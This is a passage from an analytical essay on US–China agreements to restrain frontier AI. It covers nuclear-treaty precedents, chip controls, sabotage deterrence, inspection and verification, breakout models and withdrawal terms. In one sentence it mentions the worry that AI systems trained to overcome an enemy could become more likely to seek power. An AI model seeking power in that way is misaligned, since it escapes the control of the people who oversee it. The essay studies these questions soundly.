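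The nuclear powers have kept their Article VI promise to disarm much less well than suppliers have kept the promise in Article IV. Article VI has no deadline, and once most other states had renounced the bomb, the nuclear powers had little to lose by delaying. Suppliers earned money from selling reactors, so they had a reason of their own to keep the Article IV promise.

Many of the states that gave up the nuclear option had American protection, which made it less risky to do without a bomb. It is hard to say how much the promise of protection achieved by itself. The historian Hal Brands raises this question about West Germany and South Korea, because both also had American troops on their soil, in a set of scholarly reviews (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017, *Article Review Forum 68*). Washington could offer something similar to allies that agreed not to build frontier AI. It could hardly offer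 this to China, which would want protection from the United States itself.

The NPT relied on coercion as well as rewards and guarantees. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the superpowers worked together to force reluctant states to comply. Each wanted the other's help to share the burden and to make sure that the other did not exploit the situation. They could manage this only because most states complied willingly in exchange for the treaty's benefits, which left few to coerce. The willing states also needed to know that the superpowers would restrain their neighbours. Coe and Vaynman tested this argument against a dataset of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, and concluded that the treaty and its enforcement had substantially reduced proliferation.

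Another reviewer in the forum, Leopoldo Nuti, thinks this account neglects the wider Cold War. In his view, Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany and the arrival of parity did more to bring the superpowers together. The superpowers also enforced the rules unevenly. Harold Brown, the US defence secretary under President Carter, said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

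When the NPT was agreed in 1968, nobody had to persuade either superpower to stay behind the other. The treaty is therefore a better model for an agreement in which the US and China jointly restrain everyone else than for one in which they restrain each other. Scott Bessent described something close to the first kind in May 2026, when he said the two countries would discuss how to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to the news site Domino Theory.

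### Did nuclear help spread the bomb?

A country that learns to run reactors also learns much of what it needs to build a bomb, so the reward in Article IV might have defeated the treaty's purpose. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, examined this using data on more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete it, especially if they faced security threats. Even seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists, raised the risk of proliferation, and Fuhrmann concluded that no form of nuclear assistance was free of that risk.

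Nicholas Miller reached nearly the opposite conclusion by looking at power stations instead of agreements. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counted 28 countries that had built or begun to build a power reactor, or had inherited one at independence, and never pursued nuclear weapons. Of the 17 that pursued weapons from 1954 to 2009, ten had an energy programme at some point while they did so. It came before the weapons effort in only five, and only Argentina already had a working power reactor. (Two of the ten, South Korea and Taiwan, pursued weapons despite relying on American protection.)

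Miller then calculated how likely a country was to start a weapons programme in any given year between 1954 and 2000, counting each country once for every year:

| Country's power reactors | Chance of starting a weapons programme that year | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| None running | 0.25% | 5,606 |
| At least one running | 0.17% | 592 |
| None running or under construction | 0.20% | 5,418 |
| At least one running or under construction | 0.51% | 780 |

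The last two rows suggest that energy programmes more than double the risk, but the percentages are based on only 15 decisions to start a weapons programme. Four of those were in countries with a reactor running or under construction, and one of the four was Iran, where work on the reactor had stopped before the weapons programme began. If reactors had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

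Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build with or without an energy programme. Miller ran nine statistical models, six of which controlled for economic or political differences. In seven of the nine, energy programmes were associated with slightly lower odds of pursuing weapons, and in none was the effect clearly different from zero. When Miller used the broadest measure of an energy programme and controlled for wealth and industry, having a programme was associated with 40% higher odds, whereas industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. With so few cases, these tests could easily miss a moderate effect, but they are evidence against a very large one.

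The two studies could both be right. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build a reactor, so he was measuring the spread of knowledge in general, while Miller was measuring a particular kind of industry. Miller's explanation for why the industry did so little harm is that a country with power reactors attracts inspectors and foreign spies, who may notice a weapons programme. It also depends on foreign fuel and equipment, so it has more to lose from sanctions. If so, civilian help was fairly safe because suppliers watched how it was used and could withdraw it.

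Help with AI would probably be harder to limit to peaceful uses than help with nuclear power. A power reactor cannot explode like a bomb, and a state that wants weapons has to build further facilities that inspectors can look for. But the same AI chips can train a medical model one month and a hacking model the next.

### What the United States could offer China

Chips are the obvious thing for the United States to offer, because China wants them and cannot yet make enough of its own. Domino Theory reported in May 2026 that Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening its export controls in exchange for a pact on AI safety.

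Chips would avoid some of the difficulties of money. They go out of date within a few years, so China would want further deliveries, which it would lose if it resumed racing. They also come in large numbers, unlike the handful of American bombs in 1946, so the US could deliver them in small instalments, each in return for a further period of confirmed restraint. With good chips, China could resume racing if deliveries stopped, which would give Washington a reason to continue them. That ability is also the main risk for the US, because the chips would go on working after a deal collapsed, and American companies would have helped to narrow the American lead.

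Changing the chips themselves might reduce that risk. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes mechanisms inside AI chips that would act as a trusted third party between states. They could confirm that a chip's owner was following agreed rules without revealing what else it was doing, and could enforce the rules automatically if both sides wanted. China would then depend less on Washington's continued goodwill. But Beijing would have to believe that an American-designed chip contained no hidden switch, and the rules would not cover chips that China made without the mechanisms.

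American companies could instead let Chinese users run their best models remotely without handing over the models. This looks safer for the US, but the promise is weaker because an American company can cut off access at any moment. A China that had stopped building its own models would then have no good way to respond, like a state that relies on yearly payments. The promise is more credible if Chinese developers also learn from the access, as they already do through distillation, but that makes the arrangement less safe for the US.

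A share of the profits from advanced AI is even harder to promise. Tan's model implied that sharing them would weaken the incentive to race, but the winner would have to pay only after it had won, when the loser could no longer threaten it. A jointly run laboratory would avoid this delay because its members could share control from the start. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, lists several such plans, including a Multinational AGI Consortium. A joint laboratory is the most credible of these offers because the US would have to give up exclusive control of its most valuable technology, but for the same reason it is probably the least likely.

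Sharing benefits may work better on countries that are not close to the frontier, because they give up less by agreeing to stay out of a race they have little chance of winning. The same review cites a suggestion that leading states might also gain, by winning a larger share of the world market. It also describes a proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues to use trade as the incentive, as the ozone treaty did. If the US and China both joined the scheme, smaller countries would find it costly to stay outside.

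The US could also promise to limit what it does with advanced AI. If China expected to keep its independence whoever finished first, it would have less reason to race. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the US might make such a promise believable, for instance by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how an AI system should behave. But developers cannot yet guarantee that a system will follow its document, since current training methods sometimes fail. The paper also raises the concern that if the US showed it could bind itself, adversaries might find it easier to coerce it into particular commitments.

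### Chip controls as leverage

Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, doubts that any offer would work now. He expects China to refuse any serious limit, or to break it, for as long as it thinks it can catch up. He also believes that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get technology. At the only formal meeting on AI under Biden, in 2024, the US sent technical experts to describe shared risks, and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, McGuire recommended limiting talks to safety and combining them with a campaign of "maximum pressure".

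McGuire sees three ways to change that. The US could loosen the controls, let China catch up and hope it behaves well. It could wait for an AI disaster to frighten Beijing. Or it could tighten the controls until China lost hope of catching up, the course he favours. By his estimate, the AI computing power China makes in 2026 will equal only about 2% of what American firms have, so China depends heavily on American chips. It buys them, rents them through the cloud or smuggles them, and it also uses American equipment to make its own. McGuire thinks closing all these routes could widen the American lead from eight months to between 18 and 24 months. China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would keep an agreement because superior American models would help Washington detect and punish cheating.

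It is not clear what China would gain by agreeing. McGuire wants to keep export controls out of the talks, so Beijing could not get them lifted by accepting limits on its AI. Washington would have to offer restraint of its own instead, and a two-year lead might make it less willing to do so. This is the upper end of the Goldilocks effect, where the leading state feels safe enough to refuse a deal. When China complained about chip controls at the 2024 safety meeting, it may have been trying to avoid the subject of safety, but it may also have been stating what it wanted in return for an agreement.

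Anthropic supports tighter controls for a different reason. In a memo that Domino Theory summarised, it argued that if Chinese models caught up, firms in both countries would release products sooner and spend less time making them safe, and both governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This fits the models in which close races are the most dangerous, though the controls would also slow down Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group replied that the memo did not explain how safety talks would survive such a policy. A strategy that publicly describes Chinese progress as a product of theft and loopholes, he wrote, "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier".

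Research on nuclear diplomacy gives some support to Triolo's point about publicity. Backing down in public hurts a government politically at home and abroad. Pauly (2021) argues in *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that states caught working on a bomb are more likely to stop if they can deny ever breaking the rules. Such denial is possible because most nuclear technology also has peaceful uses. The same is true of AI, since a government could switch a data centre to commercial work and claim that the centre had never had any other purpose. This would be easier after a private warning than after a public campaign.

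Chip controls also give China a strong reason to make its own chips. If Miller is right about nuclear power, outsiders have leverage over a country when it depends on their supplies and fears losing them. A state that has already cut off all supplies can no longer threaten to do so, and every new Chinese chip factory makes American supplies less valuable to China. The US could take many years to lose its leverage this way if the 2% figure is roughly right. In the meantime, it can get more from its controls by stating what China would have to do to get them relaxed. Mallaby's offer has that advantage over McGuire's plan, although Mallaby too would have to explain what the US could do if China took the chips and then broke the pact.

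### Threatening sabotage

A state could also threaten to disable a rival's most dangerous AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think a state close to building superintelligence would give its rivals a strong reason to attack the project. They could begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physically attack data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already in roughly this situation and need only recognise it.

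Hendrycks and colleagues have little faith in a voluntary pause. Armed forces want the capabilities that a pause would forbid, and without a way to check compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They think states will break treaties that are not backed by the threat of force, but they also see that threat as a route to negotiation. A state that fears an attack on its data centres has a reason to let rivals inspect them and confirm that they are running ordinary services. States could also agree not to shield their largest AI projects from attack, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences.

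This sort of threat could help with the commitment problem in payments, which is that a leading state stops paying once its rival can no longer catch up. That rival may still be able to damage a data centre, so the leading state would have a continuing reason to honour a deal. The threat is therefore at least as useful to the trailing state as to the leading one, and Beijing could use it to demand limits on American AI or a share of the benefits.

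Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more doubtful about threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects. They expect the most important projects to become much harder to penetrate, perhaps with the help of AI that repairs its own software. If covert and electronic attacks no longer worked, only physical ones would remain, and a mistaken belief about what was happening inside a building could start a war between nuclear powers. The threat also works only if every government involved believes it. A government that dismisses superintelligence as science fiction may not realise that it is crossing a line that would trigger an attack.

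Even a successful standoff might not last. Nuclear weapons changed slowly enough for each side to know roughly what it was deterring. As chips and algorithms improve, a state may eventually be able to build a dangerous AI system without a large, visible data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect deterrence only to delay the most advanced systems. They also worry that governments in a standoff would train their AI systems to overcome a powerful enemy, which could make those systems more likely to seek power.

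The threat of attack could even make inspections harder to arrange. A list of data centres could help a rival choose targets, as the Baruch Plan's survey of Soviet sites could have. A government would want some assurance that opening its sites to inspectors would make an attack less likely.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are unsure whether deterrence or an unrestrained race is more likely to lead to war, so they do not reject deterrence altogether. If deterrence gave states a few more years, they could use the time to work on safety and negotiate rules. But each government would be negotiating while preparing to attack the other's most valuable industry, and that hostility might make a deal very hard to reach.

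## Can each side check the other, and how long would a deal hold?

A promise to reward restraint or punish racing is of little use unless a government can tell what its rival is doing. The means of finding out, known as verification, range from spy satellites to inspectors inside a data centre. Rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though verification should in principle be easy to arrange, since a state that isn't cheating can allow more inspection if its rival is worried.

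### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspection strong enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned missiles also learn how to attack the base. A deal therefore needs enough openness to make cheating risky, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep its word. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions, so both sides keep arming even though a deal would leave them better off.

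In their model, a strong temptation to cheat isn't enough to prevent a deal. If inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, the two sides could agree to as much inspection as they liked, and a state that detected cheating immediately would be no worse off than if it had never signed.

Coe and Vaynman call arms control "exceedingly rare" but do not count the agreements. They instead measure the arming that took place. The three rivalries they study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

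Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear about any new one. A factory could switch from civil planes to bombers, so a limit on aircraft would have required inspectors. Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have discovered how low its stocks of war material were. France was relying on Britain's promise of protection and might have stopped believing it after learning of the shortage.

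Cold War arms control followed a similar pattern. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, and SALT succeeded after satellites could count silos. Satellites could not keep track of the mobile missiles that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 abolished. The US first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but then realised it could not accept them on its own soil. The negotiators settled for narrower access and a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

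In Iraq, Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, who wanted to see his palaces and the office that ran his personal security. The likely explanation is that he feared inspections would help the US overthrow him. The US was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings of his meetings support this explanation. The US wanted to remove the regime as well as the weapons, so it is less certain that full access would have prevented the 2003 invasion, although Coe and Vaynman believe it would have.

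The theory does not explain every case. It assumes that both sides would gain from a deal, which was probably untrue of Washington and Moscow in 1946. It also implies that states will not sign a treaty they cannot monitor, but they signed the ban on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union then secretly broke. Such treaties are common. Nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight at all, according to AMC Insights (2026), a publication of the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala. (This has nothing to do with the other 40%.)

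### Where AI stands

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe compare technologies by how easily outsiders can distinguish military uses from civilian ones, and by how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. If the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is also widespread, a close look will reveal a lot of unrelated secrets. Arms control is hardest when both conditions hold.

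Battleships were easy to check because each side could tell them from cargo ships and count them without learning much else. AI is harder to check because its military and civilian uses often share the same models and chips. Firms and governments also depend on AI more every year, so inspecting it would reveal more about their other activities.

But some parts of AI are much easier to check than others. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips in large buildings, which outsiders can count somewhat as they once counted ships. It is harder to see what the chips are doing, and hardest to know what researchers are thinking about. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman point out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. The plants were large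 and few, and inspectors there would learn little about Iran's other defences.

It isn't clear whether the US or China would find inspection more dangerous. Coe and Vaynman expect closed states to fear it more because less about them is already public, which suggests China would. But American data centres hold the models and methods that a trailing state would most like to see, so its technological lead gives the US its own reason to keep inspectors out.

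### What inspectors would do

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues caps the size of training runs. Governments would first locate existing AI chips using sales records, compulsory reports from owners, data on electricity use, intelligence and short-notice inspections. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored data centre. New chips would be easier to track because few factories can make them. Inspectors with physical access to the data centres would confirm that the chips were running existing models and not training forbidden ones. A council led by the US and China would govern the agreement, and each country would continue to use its own intelligence services to watch the other.

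Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds every year, so their treaty also restricts research.

Research is harder to check than hardware, but other fields offer precedents. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible measures. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may interview staff, for example, and American nuclear power plants have had resident inspectors since 1978. The US financial regulator has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Probably tens of thousands of people, at most, have the skills to advance frontier AI, so inspectors could plausibly interview many of them. Interviews would help much less once AI systems do most of the research.

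Some of these measures could start tomorrow and others do not exist yet. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, covers the hardware side in more detail. Taken together, the two papers suggest roughly this state of readiness:

| Question for inspectors | Main methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the existing chips? | Sales records, electricity data, intelligence, inspections | Usable now if governments cooperate |
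| Where do new chips go? | Tracking from the few factories that make them | Usable now |
| Are people doing banned research? | Whistleblowers, interviews, signed statements from staff | Usable now, though signed statements are weak evidence |
| Does a laboratory's code contain banned methods? | Automated review by an AI system | Related tools exist, but a rival would need proof that the review was honest and complete |
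| Are chips training a model or only running one? | Monitoring devices in chips and data centres | Prototypes that could not yet withstand a determined state |
| Which data went into a model? | Technical proofs of training data | Needs more research |
| Has a developer deleted every copy of a model? | None | Unsolved |

Automated code review is the closest AI equivalent to the sensor at the missile factory. It could tell inspectors that a program used a forbidden training method without revealing anything else. But the sensor was a simple device, while an AI reviewer is software that both governments would have to trust. Each would worry that the other had tampered with it or that it had missed something.

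If two governments trusted none of these devices, they could switch off their AI chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it. Inspectors could check this easily, but both governments would lose the benefits of the AI they already had. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman mention that a ban on making any motor vehicles between the world wars would have made mechanised armies easy to limit, but would have severely disrupted civilian life.

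Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem and thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies offer the best chance of finding them. To verify an AI deal, governments would therefore rely heavily on the methods they have long used to look for hidden weapons programmes, and those methods have produced errors.

Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, uses similar tools on a later timetable. As Gan describes it, the US and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, all training takes place in audited clusters, and researchers work in the open.

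The later start gives engineers more time to perfect the monitoring devices, but much more capable models would already exist when the pause began. Scher and colleagues want to stop before then, because governments would otherwise have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Plan A would therefore need better verification than the draft treaty does, at a time when AI systems could already do much of the research.

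### The price of deterring a breakout

Inspectors are useful only if their government can act on what they find. A breakout is a secret or sudden return to forbidden development in search of a decisive advantage. The response window is the time the other state has to notice and act before the cheater overtakes it. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates how much monitoring is needed to deter a breakout and whether both states would consider that monitoring worthwhile.

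In his main example, the two states agree to a 36-month pause. Each faces these payoffs, before the cost of monitoring:

| Outcome | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Gan builds these from simpler numbers. Survival is worth 1 to each state, and control of the future is worth 4, split equally unless one state breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a state's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each state.

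Without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose monitoring would expose a cheater at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the response window is *w* months. The chance that a cheater escapes notice throughout the window is e^(−*mw*). If its rival does notice, the rival resumes development and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. If not, the cheater gets 3.2. Cheating does not pay when

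2.5 ≥ 1.0 + (3.2 − 1.0)e^(−*mw*), which means *mw* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring, and each state has to pay 27*m* for it. The pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither state will pay more than 1.5, and *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The deal is possible only if

*w* ≥ 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

Gan calls this the critical window. At the start of the pause, the trailing state would need 12 months to catch up, which leaves plenty of room. But both countries continue to install chips while their models stand still. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster:

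| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs more than the pause is worth, and both states would rather race. The visible gap between their models is the same as on the first day, so no one could tell from it that the deal was about to fail.

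Better terms can make a deal last longer. Gan's simulation suggests that if both states commit to the same safety research and verify it, they could cut the risk of catastrophe by about a third. That raises the value of a joint pause from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating slightly less tempting and monitoring slightly more worthwhile, and the deal lasts until month 25.5. If monitoring costs half as much, the deal lasts until month 31.8. (After that, the 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up, so the calculation no longer applies.) If monitoring costs twice as much, there is no deal. If a state needs two months to restart its own programme, the limit falls from 18.9 months to 10.9.

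Growth in chips is the main thing that shortens the deal, so an obvious remedy is to limit that growth too. Gan treats it as given, but finds that the deal would last only 10.9 months if compute doubled every three months instead of six, so slower growth should make it last longer. If a treaty froze models but left both countries free to build data centres, enforcing it would become steadily more expensive.

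### How far to trust the dates

Gan presents all of this as an illustration and says that the values he gives to survival and control are not based on evidence, so the dates are not forecasts of how long a real treaty would last.

They also assume a low standard of deterrence. At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors would have only a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time. That is enough to deter a government that weighs average outcomes, but a complying government might want better odds. With Gan's numbers, monitoring that had a 50% chance of catching a cheater within the first 12-month window would cost each state 1.56, already more than the pause is worth to it. Monitoring would have to be much cheaper to provide the assurance legislators usually ask for.

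Another assumption is that a state loses something decisive as soon as its rival overtakes its paused models. In Gan's simulation, a leading state that failed to notice a breakout for the full 36 months would still reach top-expert AI first, because it would have more compute once it restarted. If finishing first were all that mattered, the trailing state would gain nothing from such a breakout.

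The level of danger affects both when a deal becomes possible and how long it lasts. Gan also tried the risks from the scenario behind his model, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A leading state that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a race, so its threat to restart would not be believable. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, and the deal is possible only from then until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race has a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the start, but the pause is worth less and the deal fails almost immediately.

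Finally, Gan counts the money and effort that monitoring takes, but not the danger that inspection reveals military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle. If each state also weighed that danger, it would accept less monitoring than Gan allows, and the deal would end sooner.

### Is a rival easier to watch when it is far behind?

Gan finds that deals are easier to sustain when one state is clearly ahead. In the main example, the trailing state starts six months behind and relies heavily on the leading state's ideas, so it slows down once the leading state pauses and takes 12 months to catch up. A trailing state with as much compute as the leading one relies less on those ideas. If it also starts six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

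That is well short of the critical window, so the two states could not reach a deal at the original cost. Halving the cost would make a deal possible by shrinking the critical window to 3.45 months, but growing compute would eliminate the difference in about five months, according to Gan's formula.

This complicates any plan to reward China for restraint with American chips. More chips would make China less dependent on American ideas, so it would catch up faster. In one of Gan's intermediate cases, ideas from the leading state account for 41% of the trailing state's initial progress instead of 81%. The first response window is then 7.6 months, and the deal lasts only 2.5 months. Chips that inspectors could monitor reliably would be a safer reward, but that technology isn't ready.

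Evenly matched states face a harder problem, since either one moves ahead as soon as it cheats. If merely being ahead were decisive, no amount of monitoring would be enough. If a decisive lead had to equal 12 months of full-speed progress, a deal could last 12.4 months, but if six months' worth were enough, there would be no deal.

A lead can also make a deal harder to keep. In the main example, the two states would share control equally if they returned to racing. If the leading state instead expected 55% of control and the trailing state 45%, the trailing state would gain less from cooperation and be more tempted to cheat. The limit would fall from 18.9 months to 10.8, and to 2.9 months if the leading state expected 60%. So the leading state benefits from more time to respond, but it may have to promise its rival a fair share of the future to make use of that time.

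The trailing state also has to watch the leading one. Gan's main example assumes that China, the trailing state, has a fixed 12 months to respond to an American breakout. If that window also shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, the deal lasts 12.4 months. Chinese inspectors in American data centres would then matter more than American inspectors in Chinese ones.

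### Why waiting could make verification harder

Barnett worries that governments may decide to restrain AI only after they have lost the ability to do so. He asks which developments would make it impractical for them to stop later and how many of those they could undo, but he does not ask them to stop now.

Political obstacles are often reversible. A government that refuses inspections this year can accept them next year, and AI companies can lose influence. The spread of hardware is harder to reverse. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in a small number of large data centres, but the number of chips elsewhere is growing, and governments would struggle to find them all once they had spread. A military that put many AI chips in secret facilities would create a similar problem, because it would be reluctant to let a rival's inspectors in.

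Barnett considers advances in knowledge almost impossible to reverse. Better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability every year, by estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. Even at the lowest rate, a developer three years from now could match today's results with less than 4% of the computation. A cap on training computation would therefore have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller sites. A government also cannot prove to a rival that every copy of a dangerous model trained by one of its developers is gone, even if it is telling the truth.

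Nobody knows where the point of no return is, so Barnett recommends acting early on measures that cost relatively little. Governments could start recording where chips are, pay for research on monitoring devices, and require companies to report what their models can do. The US and China could also tell each other where their main data centres are. These steps would also help with milder agreements, since slowing AI or attaching safety conditions requires much the same information as halting it.

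Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff wrote the draft treaty, so one would expect them to see the matter as urgent. The trends they describe are real, but some of the remedies are less neutral than they sound. Barnett wants to keep chip manufacturing concentrated so that new chips are easy to track. For China, this would mean continuing to depend on a supply chain that the United States can cut off.

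### How easy should it be to leave?

A government may hesitate to sign a treaty it cannot leave, especially when its view of AI could change within a year or two. But if leaving is too easy, the treaty gives the other members little protection. Finke looked at how much notice earlier treaties required before a state could withdraw: two years for the Washington Naval Treaty, six months for the START treaty on nuclear arms, and three months for the Biological Weapons Convention. Many arms treaties let a state leave if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. In practice, the state decides what counts as extraordinary, and others may disagree. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and some members still do not accept that it has left.

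For a treaty capping AI training, Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal. If a country outside the treaty suddenly got enough chips for a training run at the cap and began to build a data centre, members would need to be free to respond before it was ready. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period might leave members bound while the outsider overtook them. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, though about 28% of a sample of 86 international agreements had shorter notice periods.

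Finke chose the period with an outsider in mind, but it would also apply if the US or China wanted to leave. An open departure is less dangerous than a secret breakout because the other side knows about it at once and can restart too. Four months would be enough time to restart for a government that had kept its researchers and data centres ready, but perhaps not for one that hadn't. States that expect a partner to leave therefore have a reason to stay prepared, which would also make a breakout quicker.

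The length of the treaty raises a similar difficulty. Finke suggests five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely raising the cap. If members could not agree on its proposals, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. They would therefore not have to settle the hardest scientific questions before signing. But both this treaty and the pause in Plan A would last more than three times as long as the deal in Gan's main example. Gan suggests that a longer agreement could require faster detection as time passed, or let development restart sooner. Requiring faster detection would mean that members agreed at the outset to inspections that became more intrusive every year.

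Finke would leave out the right of withdrawal if every country with a realistic chance of building frontier AI had joined. The easy exit is mainly a precaution against countries that stay outside, so members can bind themselves more firmly as more of those countries sign.

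## What do the ozone and climate treaties show about getting many states to join?

When a harm crosses every border, a country can benefit from a treaty without joining it. If the US and China slowed AI down to avoid losing control of it, people in India and Brazil would be safer too, even if their governments had promised nothing. Economists call this free riding, and it gives each country a reason to let others make the sacrifices. Governments dealt with it with great success in the ozone treaties and much less in the climate treaties.

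### Why large treaties tend to be weak

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked what countries can achieve when no outside authority can enforce their treaty. In one of his models, any country may join or leave. Members choose the pollution cuts that are best for them as a group, while each outsider chooses the cuts that are best for itself. The treaty lasts only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

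A worked example from FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, applies this approach to ten identical countries. Each unit of pollution cut by any country is worth 10 to every country. Cutting *q* units costs a country *q*²/8, so each further unit costs more than the last. Acting alone, a country stops at 40 units, because the next one would cost it more than 10. If all ten acted for the common good, each would cut 400 units.

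| Members | Cut by each member | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

Each member of a four-country treaty gets 5,600. A member that left would get 6,200 as an outsider to the remaining treaty of three, so it leaves. Three countries will stay in, and the world gets 57,200 out of a possible 200,000.

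The limit of three holds whatever the total number of countries. Suppose a treaty has *k* members and one leaves. The leaver goes back to cutting 40 units instead of 40*k*, which saves it 200(*k*² − 1). Each remaining member now counts the benefit to one country fewer, so it cuts 40 units less. The extra pollution from both changes does the leaver 800(*k* − 1) of damage. The saving is larger than the damage whenever *k* is above three. The remaining members do punish the leaver by cutting less, but only as far as serves their own interests, and in a large treaty that is far too little to deter a country from leaving.

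With other assumptions about costs and benefits, the model can produce treaties with many members, but only when full cooperation would be hardly any better than none. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calls this the "small coalition paradox": treaties that rely on their members' own interests tend to be either small or shallow, meaning that members promise little beyond what they would have done anyway.

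### A treaty the United States would have kept alone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 looks like an exception, because nearly every country joined and the cuts were deep. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina suggested that CFCs were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from harmful sunlight.

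The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributes the treaty's success largely to how much the US stood to gain. These are the estimates that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made at the time, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | US benefits | US costs | Ozone loss by 2050 | Ozone loss by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | – | – | 15.7% | 50% |
| The US alone follows the treaty's rules | 1,373 | 21 | 10.4% | 49% |
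| The treaty takes effect | 3,575 | 21 | 1.9% | 1.2% |

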